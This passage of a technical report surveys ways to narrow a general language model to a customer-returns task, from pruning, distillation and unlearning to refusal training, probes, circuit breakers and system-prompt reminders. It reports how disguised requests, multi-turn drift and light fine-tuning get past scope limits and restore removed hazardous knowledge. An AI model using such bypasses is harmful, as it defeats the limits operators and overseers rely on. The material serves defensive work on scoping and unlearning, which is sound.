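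The plan relies on the fact that nobody can work out some kinds of knowledge from first principles. However intelligent a system is, it can't guess the Chinese word for "refund", so it won't learn Chinese vocabulary if developers leave it out and control what the system reads. Drexler accepted that a system may infer other things from what developers teach it, and that these inferences are extraordinarily hard to judge for informal knowledge of the world, the kind that fills customers' messages.

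Today's language models learn to follow instructions and learn about subjects such as medicine from much the same training, so a developer has no model to start from that can follow instructions but lacks specialist knowledge. Researchers have mostly started with the full model instead and deleted parts of it, trained another model to imitate it, or trained it to lose chosen knowledge.

### Choosing which parts to delete

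Pruning usually removes weights in groups. A neuron, for example, has weights that bring signals in and weights that pass its result on, and a developer who prunes the neuron deletes both. To decide which neurons to delete, Michaud and colleagues gave each group of weights g an ablation score:

s(g) = |L(θ) − L(θ without g)|

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and L is its average loss on examples of the wanted task. If the loss is 1.30 with a neuron and 1.31 without it, the neuron's score is 0.01. The developer deletes the lowest-scoring neurons first.

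Measuring every score directly means testing the model once for each neuron, which takes too long for a large model. The gradient gives a cheaper estimate, summed over the weights i in the group:

ŝ(g) = |Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) × (−θᵢ)|

The estimate multiplies the rate at which the loss changes with the weight by the change in the weight when it is deleted. For a weight of 0.5 and a rate of 0.02, the estimate is 0.01. One gradient calculation covers every neuron, but the estimate assumes that the rate stays constant as the weight goes to zero. Michaud and colleagues checked the estimate in a language model by comparing the logarithms of estimated and measured scores. The correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the channels that carry signals from layer to layer, where the estimate was close to useless.

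A developer can also train the model to become easier to prune. The group lasso adds a penalty R to the loss, so training minimises

L(θ) + λR(θ), where R(θ) = Σ over groups of √(sum of θᵢ² in the group)

A group with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to R, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls a group toward zero with the same force no matter how small its weights are, so a group that does nothing for the wanted task keeps shrinking until the developer can delete it harmlessly. If the training examples come only from the wanted task, nothing counteracts the pull on groups that serve only other tasks.

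### What pruning did to unwanted skills

Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learnt two separate families of the parity puzzles from their work on breadth. They wanted to keep one family's combined puzzle and remove the other's. Some neurons mattered for most of the puzzles, even across families. When the researchers pruned as far as they could without permanently losing the wanted puzzle, a little further training often restored some of the network's ability to solve the unwanted one. Entanglement varied with the network's random starting point, and in some networks pruning alone removed the unwanted puzzle.

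The group lasso worked better. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted puzzle with the penalty, the researchers could prune more of the network and could not recover its ability to solve the unwanted puzzle at any level of pruning. This is good evidence of a capability limit, but only in a toy network with two skills that had no reason to depend on each other. Skills in commercial systems can overlap, since the reading ability a returns assistant needs is also useful for medicine and programming.

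Michaud and colleagues compared ways of making a small network that recognises handwritten even digits. They started with a network of two 1,200-neuron layers that recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They pruned it in two ways, used it to teach smaller networks, and trained other small networks from scratch. Each method had to reach 97% accuracy on the even digits. Pruning gave better combinations of network size and training data than the other methods, and only aggressive pruning could consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

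Michaud and colleagues then tried to specialise Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion weights, in predicting Python code. Its loss rose quickly as they deleted neurons, but a short period of further training on Python, known as recovery training, brought the loss down again. For a given model size and amount of new data, pruning followed by recovery training gave much better results than training a model from scratch or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison doesn't count the data used to pretrain Llama-3.2-1B, which is fair only if the developer can download that model instead of having to train it. The researchers call the result tentative because they didn't tune the training settings for each model size.

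The choice of which neurons to delete hardly mattered. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons did less damage at first than deleting neurons at random, but recovery training closed the gap. In one comparison, the carefully pruned model got back to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one reached 1.301 after the same number of steps. Recovery training seems to have rebuilt the skill from whatever neurons were left, and the method had not found a separate set of "Python neurons" to keep.

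This makes it hard to guess what else the smaller model could do. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the digit networks on odd digits or the Llama models on anything except Python. The experiments therefore show how few resources a developer needs to make a small, competent specialist, but they don't measure how narrow it is.

### Removing experts from larger models

Many recent language models are already divided into parts that a developer can remove. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The term "expert" is misleading because nobody assigns the subnetworks to subjects, but the router may still use different ones for code than for poetry.

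In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, a preprint under review, independent researcher Jha (2026) measured what such a model kept and what it lost. He used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts in each of 40 layers. He ran about 3 million tokens of text through it, 70% coding material and 30% general, and scored each expert by how strongly it contributed when the router chose it. He then deleted the lowest-scoring experts in each layer and did no further training. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of Python exercises that a computer marks by running the answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

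| Experts kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 89.0% | 75.9% | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 89.6% | 72.8% | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 86.0% | 73.3% | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 78.7% | 65.9% | 5.45 | 30.92 |

After half its experts were removed, the model did as well as before on one set of exercises and 4.5 points worse on the other, but its perplexity on general chat more than doubled. Removing half the experts from a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, caused no statistically detectable drop on either set, but its perplexity on general text rose 3.5-fold. Translation may allow similar cuts. Jha reports that *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) removed half of a model's experts with negligible loss, and three-quarters after a short round of fine-tuning.

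Random deletion failed badly here. Qwen models that kept a random half of their experts averaged 26.8% on HumanEval+, and the equivalent Gemma models averaged 14.2%. This seems to contradict the Llama result, but Michaud and colleagues gave their randomly pruned models recovery training, whereas Jha gave his none. They also scored their models only on prediction, while Jha tested whether his could write working programs. One of his randomly pruned Qwen models predicted code better than the original, with a perplexity of 4.82, yet solved 58 percentage points fewer HumanEval+ exercises. A model can be good at predicting the next token of correct code and still go wrong when it has to continue from its own output. The randomly pruned Llama models might therefore have been worse at writing programs than their loss suggests.

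Jha tried the most obvious way to narrow a model to coding, which was to divide each expert's importance for coding by its importance for general text and keep the experts with the highest ratios. The model's HumanEval+ score fell to 20.1%, and it often repeated itself in loops. This method removed experts that contribute a lot to every kind of text, including code, by handling things like syntax and formatting. A model pruned for one task has to keep these experts, and nobody knows how much of the original model's breadth they preserve.

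The best method of selecting experts also differed between the two models. The method that worked on Qwen lowered Gemma's HumanEval+ score by 16.5 points when half the experts were removed, while the method that worked on Gemma made Qwen collapse when only a quarter of its experts remained. A company therefore can't safely copy a method developed on another model.

### A smaller model may still be a general one

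The rise in perplexity on general chat shows that the coding models lost something, but it doesn't show which abilities they lost. Jha calls perplexity a coarse measure of lost ability, and his randomly pruned models show how misleading it can be. A coding model with a perplexity of 12 on general chat might still give a passable diagnosis of a sore shoulder, and testing that would require asking it medical questions.

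Other work gives reason to doubt that deletion alone narrows a model, because up to a point a developer can make a model smaller and leave it almost as broad. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) used general text to choose which experts to keep, and could remove about half of them while matching the original scores. The pattern was similar across subjects, which suggests that many experts are redundant. The paper accepts that choosing experts with text from one domain might reveal sharper differences. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that domain skills depend on particular neurons within and across experts. Six models retained 90% to 98% of their average performance with only the 75% of neurons that mattered most across several domains, but 44% to 88% when only half the neurons were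 kept.

In *TAPIOCA* (2026), removing any layer from models fine-tuned for mathematics lowered their accuracy in mathematics but could raise their scores on other tasks. Models fine-tuned for code showed the same pattern. A shop that fine-tuned a model on product returns and then removed layers might therefore undo some of the specialisation.

Recovery training can also bring back general ability. After cutting Qwen to a quarter of its experts, Jha trained it on 1,863 of the original model's answers. Its HumanEval+ score rose from 78.7% to 84.1%, regaining about half of what it had lost, but it also got better at predicting general chat, where its perplexity fell from 30.9 to 9.4. The prompts for those answers came from the same mixture of coding and general text that he had used to choose the experts, so part of the training was general. A shop could train only on returns and supporting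 skills. That might bring back less general ability, but the shop would have to test it.

A company that only wants to save memory has little reason to prune a model, because it can quantise it instead, which stores each weight with fewer bits and keeps every expert. Jha found that whenever the available memory could hold the full Qwen model at 3 bits or more per weight, quantising it was at least as good as pruning it, and on MBPP+ significantly better than the pruned version he compared it with. Pruning did better only when there was less memory than that. It also didn't make the model generate text faster, because each token still went through the same number of experts. The cheapest way to run a model on modest hardware therefore tends to preserve its breadth, and a company that prunes to make a model narrower should expect to lose some competence.

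Removing one unwanted skill from a model may be easier than removing everything except the wanted one. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) deleted the neurons that mattered most to a model's task. Performance on that task collapsed once about 10% of the neurons were gone, while performance on unrelated tasks stayed largely stable. A shop could in principle use this method to remove a model's programming ability. But the paper also found that light fine-tuning could effectively restore performance after heavy pruning, so the shop would need to know how quickly fine-tuning would bring that ability back.

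### Training another model to imitate the general one

Distillation doesn't require the developer to find the right neurons. A general model acts as the teacher, and a second model, the student, learns to reproduce its predictions. Suppose a training message begins "I'm returning these shoes because they're too" and the next word is "small". Ordinary training only teaches the student to expect "small". The teacher might give "small" a probability of 60%, "big" 25% and "tight" 10%, and distillation trains the student to match all of these. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, use the standard combined loss:

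L = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_teacher

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. L_teacher is Σ q(w) log[q(w)/p(w)] averaged over positions in the text, where q(w) and p(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token w. This sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree exactly. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how closely the student follows the teacher.

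Even if the shop used only conversations about returns as training text, the student could learn things that are useful for other jobs, because the teacher's probabilities contain information that isn't in the text. In the example, they show that "big" and "tight" are also plausible complaints about shoes.

Experiments by Lu and Liu suggest that general ability passes easily from teacher to student. They trained students with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, using 24 different teachers. One teacher was the same size as the student but had trained on six times as much text. Compared with ordinary training, it improved the student's predictions by 3.3% on similar web text and by 7.6% on 11 other collections, including computer code, court cases and medical questions. Even a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student improved predictions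 by 1.0% on the similar web text and 3.5% on the other collections. This helps competence, but it means that a developer can't assume a distilled student is narrow.

Educational web text covers many subjects, so these students had plenty of chances to learn about law and medicine. The experiments don't show what a student would learn from returns conversations alone, but they suggest that a shop doesn't need to pay for the largest teacher. At the highest amount of teacher training, the teacher with 1.7 billion weights raised the student's average score on practical tests by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion weights raised it by 2.8%.

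Developers can also distil from a model that is already a specialist. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the general model Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions and answers in several ways. Each resulting specialist then wrote out reasoning and answers, which the researchers filtered for correctness and used to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The table compares full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with a method that changes only selected layers.

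| Model | Chemistry tasks like those in training | Other chemistry | Reasoning, mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 19.34 | 60.19 | 42.22 |
| Specialist, full fine-tuning | 59.65 | 57.72 | 33.60 |
| Its student | 40.55 | 46.14 | 25.20 |
| Specialist, selected layers | 29.61 | 60.20 | 44.03 |
| Its student | 29.54 | 60.47 | 42.11 |

Higher-scoring teachers tended to have higher-scoring students, with a rank correlation of 0.957 across 27 comparisons in chemistry, physics and translation. Tu and colleagues could also adjust the balance by penalising the specialist for departing from the original model's predictions. Increasing the penalty tenfold lowered the chemistry specialist's score on tasks like those in training from 39.43 to 22.42 and raised its score outside chemistry from 29.97 to 36.10. Its students' scores changed in the same directions.

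A shop that sets this penalty low to get a model that is good at returns and poor at coding could end up with an assistant that handles familiar returns well but makes mistakes with a new kind of product. The fully fine-tuned specialist's student became much worse even at other chemistry, which a narrow chemistry model should be able to do.

The low scores may not mean that the model had lost the knowledge, either. On chemistry questions, the fully fine-tuned specialist completed its reasoning properly only 8.9% of the time, and that reasoning averaged 233 words, compared with 2,476 for the original. A model that has stopped working through problems will do badly in mathematics even if it still has the knowledge to solve them. Each student also began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, with all its abilities, and Tu and colleagues didn't measure how much training it would take to restore the lost ones.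 A student that starts from random weights is a better test of whether distillation leaves skills out, and researchers working on unlearning have run that test.

### Unlearning and how quickly it comes undone

A shop that wants to remove one named subject, such as medicine, can try to make the model unlearn it. RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford compared with token filtering, trains the model to minimise the sum of two terms:

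L = L_misdirect + L_preserve

The first term pushes the model's internal activity at chosen layers toward a random direction when the model reads text in the forget domain, so later layers receive something close to noise. The second term penalises any change from the original model's activity on text in the retain domain. Both terms use mean squared error. Simpler methods work on the model's outputs instead. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget domain while lowering it on the retain domain. MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible next token about the same probability on text from the forget domain.

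These methods can make a model seem to have lost knowledge, but further training soon brings it back. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning a model treated with RMU on as few as 10 unrelated examples can restore most of the hazardous abilities that RMU was meant to remove. The survey reports the conclusion that unlearning mainly hides knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) found that 10 steps of fine-tuning reversed another common method, NPO, in a test of removing the text of the Harry Potter books. The paper's own model relearned the books about as slowly as one never trained on them, but such a model has to be designed for removal from the start, so this doesn't help a shop that has downloaded an existing model.

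O'Brien and colleagues reported that even unlearning methods designed to resist tampering typically withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Whether this matters depends on who can train the model. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that held up well against attackers who could only send prompts, including reworded questions and jailbreaks, but less well against those who could fine-tune the model on the forgotten material. A shop's customers can only send prompts, but the shop itself could accidentally restore the model's medical knowledge by training it on returns. The shop should therefore do its ordinary fine-tuning before the unlearning, or repeat the medical tests after fine-tuning.

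### Distilling after unlearning

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows that good test results can't prove a model has lost knowledge. The researchers trained one small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. This is the best result an unlearning method based on outputs could be expected to achieve. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights had kept something useful for Korean that didn't show in its outputs.

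They also trained a third model to imitate the English-only one, this time starting from random weights. It behaved the same way as the others but relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same thing happened when they tried to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division. A model that starts from random weights can learn only what is in its training data, so it doesn't inherit skills that the model it imitates has but doesn't display.

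Developers don't have a perfect English-only model to imitate, which is why they need unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore applied a standard unlearning method to the bilingual model, then used it as a teacher, distilling it into a new model with random weights. This made relearning much slower, sometimes nearly as slow as after perfect filtering. However, the method depends on a good teacher. In the arithmetic test, unlearning with MaxEnt left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling from it worked less well.

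Training a new model from scratch costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it. Their method, UNDO, sets the new weights to

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise and β sets its size. With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from random weights. After adding the noise, they repaired the student by distilling from the undamaged unlearned model until it got back to at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or until it had seen all the pretraining data once. The more they damaged the model, the longer the repair took and the harder the removed skill was to relearn. A value of 0.2 already helped with Korean, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

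At its strongest setting, UNDO made the small models as resistant as perfect filtering would have, while using 60% to 80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This saves resources for the developer of a new model, but a company that has downloaded a finished model could have to pay for most of a pretraining run.

A cheaper version of UNDO did less well on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, using WMDP's questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as it had originally trained on. Relearning became slower, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. The researchers suspect that they didn't train it for long enough. The method makes most commercial sense for a company that already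 plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because it could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

Pruned models recover their competence quickly because they keep many of the general model's weights, but these results suggest that the same weights may also help them recover unwanted skills. A distilled model that starts from random weights avoids this risk but has to learn the wanted skill again, which is why distillation did worse than pruning in the Llama experiment. None of these studies compared the two methods on both cost and relearning, so a company choosing between them would have to make that comparison itself.

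Lee and colleagues removed one named subject and kept everything else, as the filtering experiments did. The closest current equivalent to Drexler's specialist would be a student model that starts from random weights and learns only from text about returns and the skills that support that task. It would have few hidden abilities to recover, but the evidence on parity and on small datasets suggests it might not become competent.

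### A procedure for a team with open weights

Suppose the shop has a downloaded model, 10,000 past returns with known outcomes, and a written scope. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Test the original model.** Set aside 1,000 of the returns for testing. Score the model on them, on each supporting skill in the scope, and on several out-of-scope subjects, including some that nobody plans to remove. The team needs these scores to tell later what it has taken away.
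2. **Decide whether to cut at all.** If the purpose is to save memory, try quantising the model to 3 or 4 bits per weight first. If customers will only ever send prompts and the out-of-scope abilities are harmless, training the model to decline may be enough.
3. **Fine-tune on returns, then prune in stages.** Choose what to delete using both returns and examples of the supporting skills, so that the model doesn't lose the ability to count days or recognise a report of a burn. Compare at least two ways of ranking experts or neurons, along with a random selection. After removing a quarter, then a half, have the model process test returns from start to finish, because its loss can look healthy when its answers don't.
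4. **Repair the model on in-scope material only.** Use returns and supporting skills, without general chat, and run the out-of-scope tests again afterwards. If programming recovers along with returns, try a larger cut or accept that the two share too much of the model.
5. **Unlearn any subject that has to go.** For medicine, write the retain set carefully, since it has to include product safety. Try several unlearning settings and keep the one with the best balance between the two domains. If the budget allows, distil the result into a new or partly randomised model.
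6. **Try to bring the removed skills back.** Measure the relearning cost on medical text and again on harmless unrelated text, each at several learning rates, and record the fastest recovery.
7. **Test the version that customers will use.** Quantising or converting a model can change it. Jha twice found that his software was testing a model without the recovery training he thought he had given it, once because rounding had erased the small changes, so the team should check that the weights in the final file really differ from the earlier ones.

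If the model regains its medical ability after a few dozen training steps in the sixth stage, the team has only limited its behaviour, not removed the ability, whatever the method is called. That may still be good enough for a chat window, as long as the shop keeps the weights private.

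## Making a general model decline out-of-scope requests

If limiting a model's behaviour is enough for a shop, it can get the model to decline requests that aren't about returns, without pruning it or making it unlearn anything. This is the cheapest and most common way to narrow a general model. The simplest version needs only a system prompt, a block of instructions that the shop's software places before every conversation. Someone on the returns desk could draft one in an afternoon. Other versions need some training, or a second model that checks each request.

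### Five ways to set the limit

Yunis and colleagues at IBM compared five methods on small open models. In each experiment, they chose one or more kinds of request for the model to accept, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and others for it to reject.

In their system prompt, they listed the permitted tasks and instructed the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. They kept this prompt when they tested the other four methods.

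Supervised fine-tuning used 2,048 valid requests paired with correct answers and 2,048 out-of-scope requests paired with the fixed refusal. The training loss covered only the replies, so that the model wouldn't memorise the requests.

Preference training teaches a model to favour one of two replies to the same request. The researchers marked the correct answer as better than the refusal for valid requests, and the refusal as better for out-of-scope ones. A penalty kept the model's predictions close to its original ones.

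A probe is a small, separate network that accepts or rejects a request based on the model's internal activity while the model processes it. Adding a probe leaves the model unchanged. The researchers averaged each layer's activity over the whole request, joined the averages and trained the probe on the result.

Circuit breakers retrain the model so that out-of-scope requests disrupt its processing. The method has one loss term for each kind of request:

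L_accept = ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖²

L_reject = max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x)))

Here r(x) is the original model's internal activity at chosen layers when it reads request x, and r′(x) is the activity of the model in training. The first term applies to valid requests and is zero if their activity hasn't changed. The second applies to out-of-scope requests and uses the cosine between the old and new activity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activity for these requests away from its original direction until later layers can no longer use it. The total loss is α(t)L_accept + β(t)L_reject, where α and β change the balance between the terms during training.

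A model with circuit breakers often responds to an out-of-scope request by repeating the same token. The shop's software would have to catch this and send the customer a polite refusal instead.

### Results with several permitted tasks

The returns assistant has several jobs, such as checking dates, explaining policy and creating labels, so the most relevant experiments are those that permit more than one task. Yunis and colleagues ran two, both on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In the first, the model was allowed to do six kinds of text classification and generation tasks, and learned to reject mathematics and programming. The job score, from 0 to 1, measures accuracy or overlap with a reference answer, depending on the task. The unfamiliar requests, such as quiz questions and recipe requests, were of kinds the model hadn't seen in this training.

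| Method | Job score | Valid requests refused | Familiar out-of-scope requests refused | Unfamiliar out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | – | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |

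In the second experiment, the researchers swapped the accepted and rejected tasks:

| Method | Job score | Valid requests refused | Familiar out-of-scope requests refused | Unfamiliar out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.15 | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 0.23 | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | – | 4% | 100% | 93% |
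| Circuit breakers | 0.14 | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.27 | 26% | 100% | 64% |

Fine-tuning performed best in the first experiment and refused only 1% of valid requests, but it refused just 28% of unfamiliar out-of-scope requests, which was worse than the system prompt alone. The probe caught 91% of those requests but wrongly refused 19% of valid ones. If a shop received 1,000 valid and 1,000 unfamiliar out-of-scope requests, a fine-tuned model with these rates would refuse 10 valid requests and answer 720 out-of-scope ones. The probe would refuse 190 valid requests and let 90 out-of-scope ones through.

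In the first table, adding circuit breakers after fine-tuning preserved the job score and raised refusals of unfamiliar requests to 54%. In the second, the same combination refused 26% of valid requests. The best method therefore depended on the task, so a shop would need to test a method on returns before choosing it.

### Why the rejected examples must vary

Suppose a shop wants a model to handle only returns, but the only requests it trains the model to refuse are for Python code. The model can score perfectly in training by refusing anything that looks like code, and it will then still write poems when asked. If the training examples also include refusals of poems, recipes, homework and legal questions, a rule such as "refuse unless this is about a return" becomes easier to learn than a long list of separate exceptions.

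Yunis and colleagues tested this by using more kinds of rejected request while keeping the total at 2,048. Circuit breakers judged unfamiliar requests better than fine-tuning did when there was little variety, but fine-tuning became much stronger as variety increased. The two tables fit this pattern, since fine-tuning refused 28% of unfamiliar requests after seeing two kinds of rejected task and 52% after six, although the permitted tasks also differed.

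The number of examples mattered less. Most of the methods worked quite well with as few as 128, so the shop would probably gain more from a few hundred varied requests than from thousands of similar ones.

The training data should also include near misses. In another experiment, the model had to summarise news but refuse to summarise anything else. All the trained methods worked when their training included requests for other kinds of summary to reject. Without those examples, only the probe and the methods with circuit breakers did well. For the returns assistant, near misses might include complaints about late deliveries, warranty claims and requests for shopping advice.

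The researchers also examined how training changed the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning and preference training altered it mainly at the end of a request, whereas circuit breakers altered it throughout. The researchers suggest this is why circuit breakers held up better against several ways of tricking the model into answering. The system prompt and fine-tuning did poorly in those tests, and no method came close to stopping every attempt.

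Despite that advantage, Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless varied examples are scarce. Circuit breakers were hard to tune because small changes in training length could make results much better or worse, and the right layers differed between models. The probe, however, performed poorly on the smallest models.

This work dates from 2024, and none of its models had more than about 8 billion parameters. Newer and larger models follow instructions much better, so a system prompt would probably work better in a product built in 2026 than it did in these tests.

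### Plain and disguised requests

Lei and colleagues tested stronger models in 2025, using only system prompts. Each of the 21 *OffTopicEval* assistants, which include a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler, received 50 in-scope questions in each of three languages, along with 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the exam questions to look like part of each assistant's job without changing the information requested.

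The harmonic-mean score is 2ar/(a + r), where a is the percentage of in-scope questions the model accepts and r is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. For Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters, a is 99.05 and r is 64.01, so the score is about 77.8. The table shows English results for all six closed models and some of the 20 open ones.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
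|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.71% | 94.22% | 18.21% | 63.78 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |
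| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |

Lei and colleagues singled out Llama-3.3, Gemma-3 (27B) and the largest Qwen-3, which on average failed to refuse 12% of plain requests. The paper's introduction gives their failure rate on disguised requests as 71%, but its detailed results show a rate of 83%, which is 71 percentage points higher than for plain requests. Across the 12 open models in the main English comparison, the average failure rates were about 30% for plain requests and 74% for disguised ones.

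The best closed models did far better, so instructions alone can limit a model's behaviour fairly well. But price and reputation don't reliably predict how well a model stays in scope. GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised out-of-scope requests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost all the plain ones. The separate rates for valid and out-of-scope requests matter as well as the score, because Mistral scored slightly higher than the largest Qwen-3 even though it refused over a quarter of valid requests.

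Exam questions are an unusual kind of out-of-scope request. Few customers would send a returns desk a multiple-choice question about anatomy, and the format may make undisguised questions easy to spot. Disguising the questions may also have changed what some of them asked. A language model judged that 98.55% of the disguised versions kept the original content, but in a separate check on the bank helper, five models gave the same answer to both versions only 73% to 77% of the time. Their accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower on the disguised versions, so a customer who gets past the limit may also receive a worse answer.

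Letting a model reason before it replied didn't reliably help. With reasoning, the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen-3 refused 4% of disguised requests, down from 17%, but the 30-billion-weight version refused 93%, up from 24%.

Accepting one out-of-scope request can also make a model less likely to refuse others for the rest of the conversation. In one experiment, an assistant for human-resources questions received a disguised request it was known to accept, then was tested again. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% for plain out-of-scope requests and from 68.92% to 2.79% for disguised ones. The shop could reduce this risk by screening each new message without the earlier replies, or by starting a fresh conversation once it notices a mistake.

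### Reminding the model of its job

Longer system prompts made models refuse more. Lei and colleagues divided their system prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. Mistral refused 7% of disguised requests with only the first part and 77% with all eight. But the share of valid requests it accepted fell from 91% to 72%.

The researchers then tried adding a short reminder after each customer's message. One version tells the model to disregard the text above it, focus on the system prompt and then respond. The other tells the model to restate the customer's request in its simplest form and respond to that, which removes much of the disguise.

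| Model | Score without reminder | Pointing back to the system prompt | Restating the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 53.92 | 94.99 | 77.25 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 65.10 | 91.86 | 83.20 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 71.92 | 86.80 | 88.57 |
| Mistral (24B) | 80.99 | 88.66 | 84.64 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 63.92 | 51.19 | 57.50 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 91.89 | 92.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 71.44 | 83.57 |

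Adding one sentence that pointed Llama-3.3 back to its system prompt raised its refusals of disguised out-of-scope requests from 4% to 85% and lowered its acceptance of valid ones by less than two percentage points. The same sentence cut acceptance of valid requests from 74% to 37% for Gemma-3 and from 97% to 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Mistral improved in English, but in Hindi its acceptance of valid requests fell from 67% to 19%, so a shop that serves customers in several languages should test any reminder in each of them.

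Activation steering pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while the model runs. Lei and colleagues tried it on three small models and two assistants. It raised scores by 3 to 17 points, but they had to search for the right layer and strength in each case. *Steering to Say No* (2026) had more success with models that read images as well as text, where its version of steering produced more refusals of out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning did in 41 of 48 settings.

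### Requests that are partly in scope

A single customer message can contain both in-scope and out-of-scope requests. Someone might write, "The heating pad didn't help my shoulder. Can I send it back, and what should I try instead?" A good assistant would process the return and decline to give medical advice. A model that has learned to give one fixed refusal has to either accept or refuse the whole message.

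In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with models from 2025 and 2026. They first examined 1,000 labelled cases from working chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. Those cases were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others. They then invented 30 companies with 882 rules in total, wrote 900 requests that each involved several rules, and listed in advance what a correct reply must include and avoid.

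In a comparison of five models, error rates ranged from 2.42% to 4.15% when each rule came up alone. When the same models had to apply the rules together, the rates rose to between 15.89% and 49.33%. One group of requests mixed permitted and forbidden parts, as the heating-pad message does:

| Model | Errors on partly in-scope requests | Errors on all combined requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.19% | 15.89% |
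| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.29% | 18.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.15% | 27.00% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.73% | 28.89% |
| Qwen3.5 | 37.91% | 42.89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.43% | 49.33% |

Models usually either left out help they should have given or included something forbidden, but not both. They also tended to release information before checking a condition. For example, a shop's model could read out an order's details before confirming who is asking.

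Liu and colleagues chose requests that would expose mistakes, so these rates are much higher than a shop should expect from everyday messages. Two models made errors on only 4.03% of requests generated from the raw policies without this selection method. But the automatic judge missed 30.4% of the errors that people found, so the published rates probably understate the failures on the chosen requests. When the method was used to test real products, three American city chatbots gave wrong replies to 44 of 90 requests.

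The low error rates for single rules suggest that current models follow a written scope fairly well when a request is simple. None of these requests came from an adversary trying to hide what they wanted, so the results don't show whether newer models have closed the gap that Lei and colleagues found. The shop would do better to train and test on mixed requests, with replies that help with the return and decline the rest.

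### A topic classifier in front of the model

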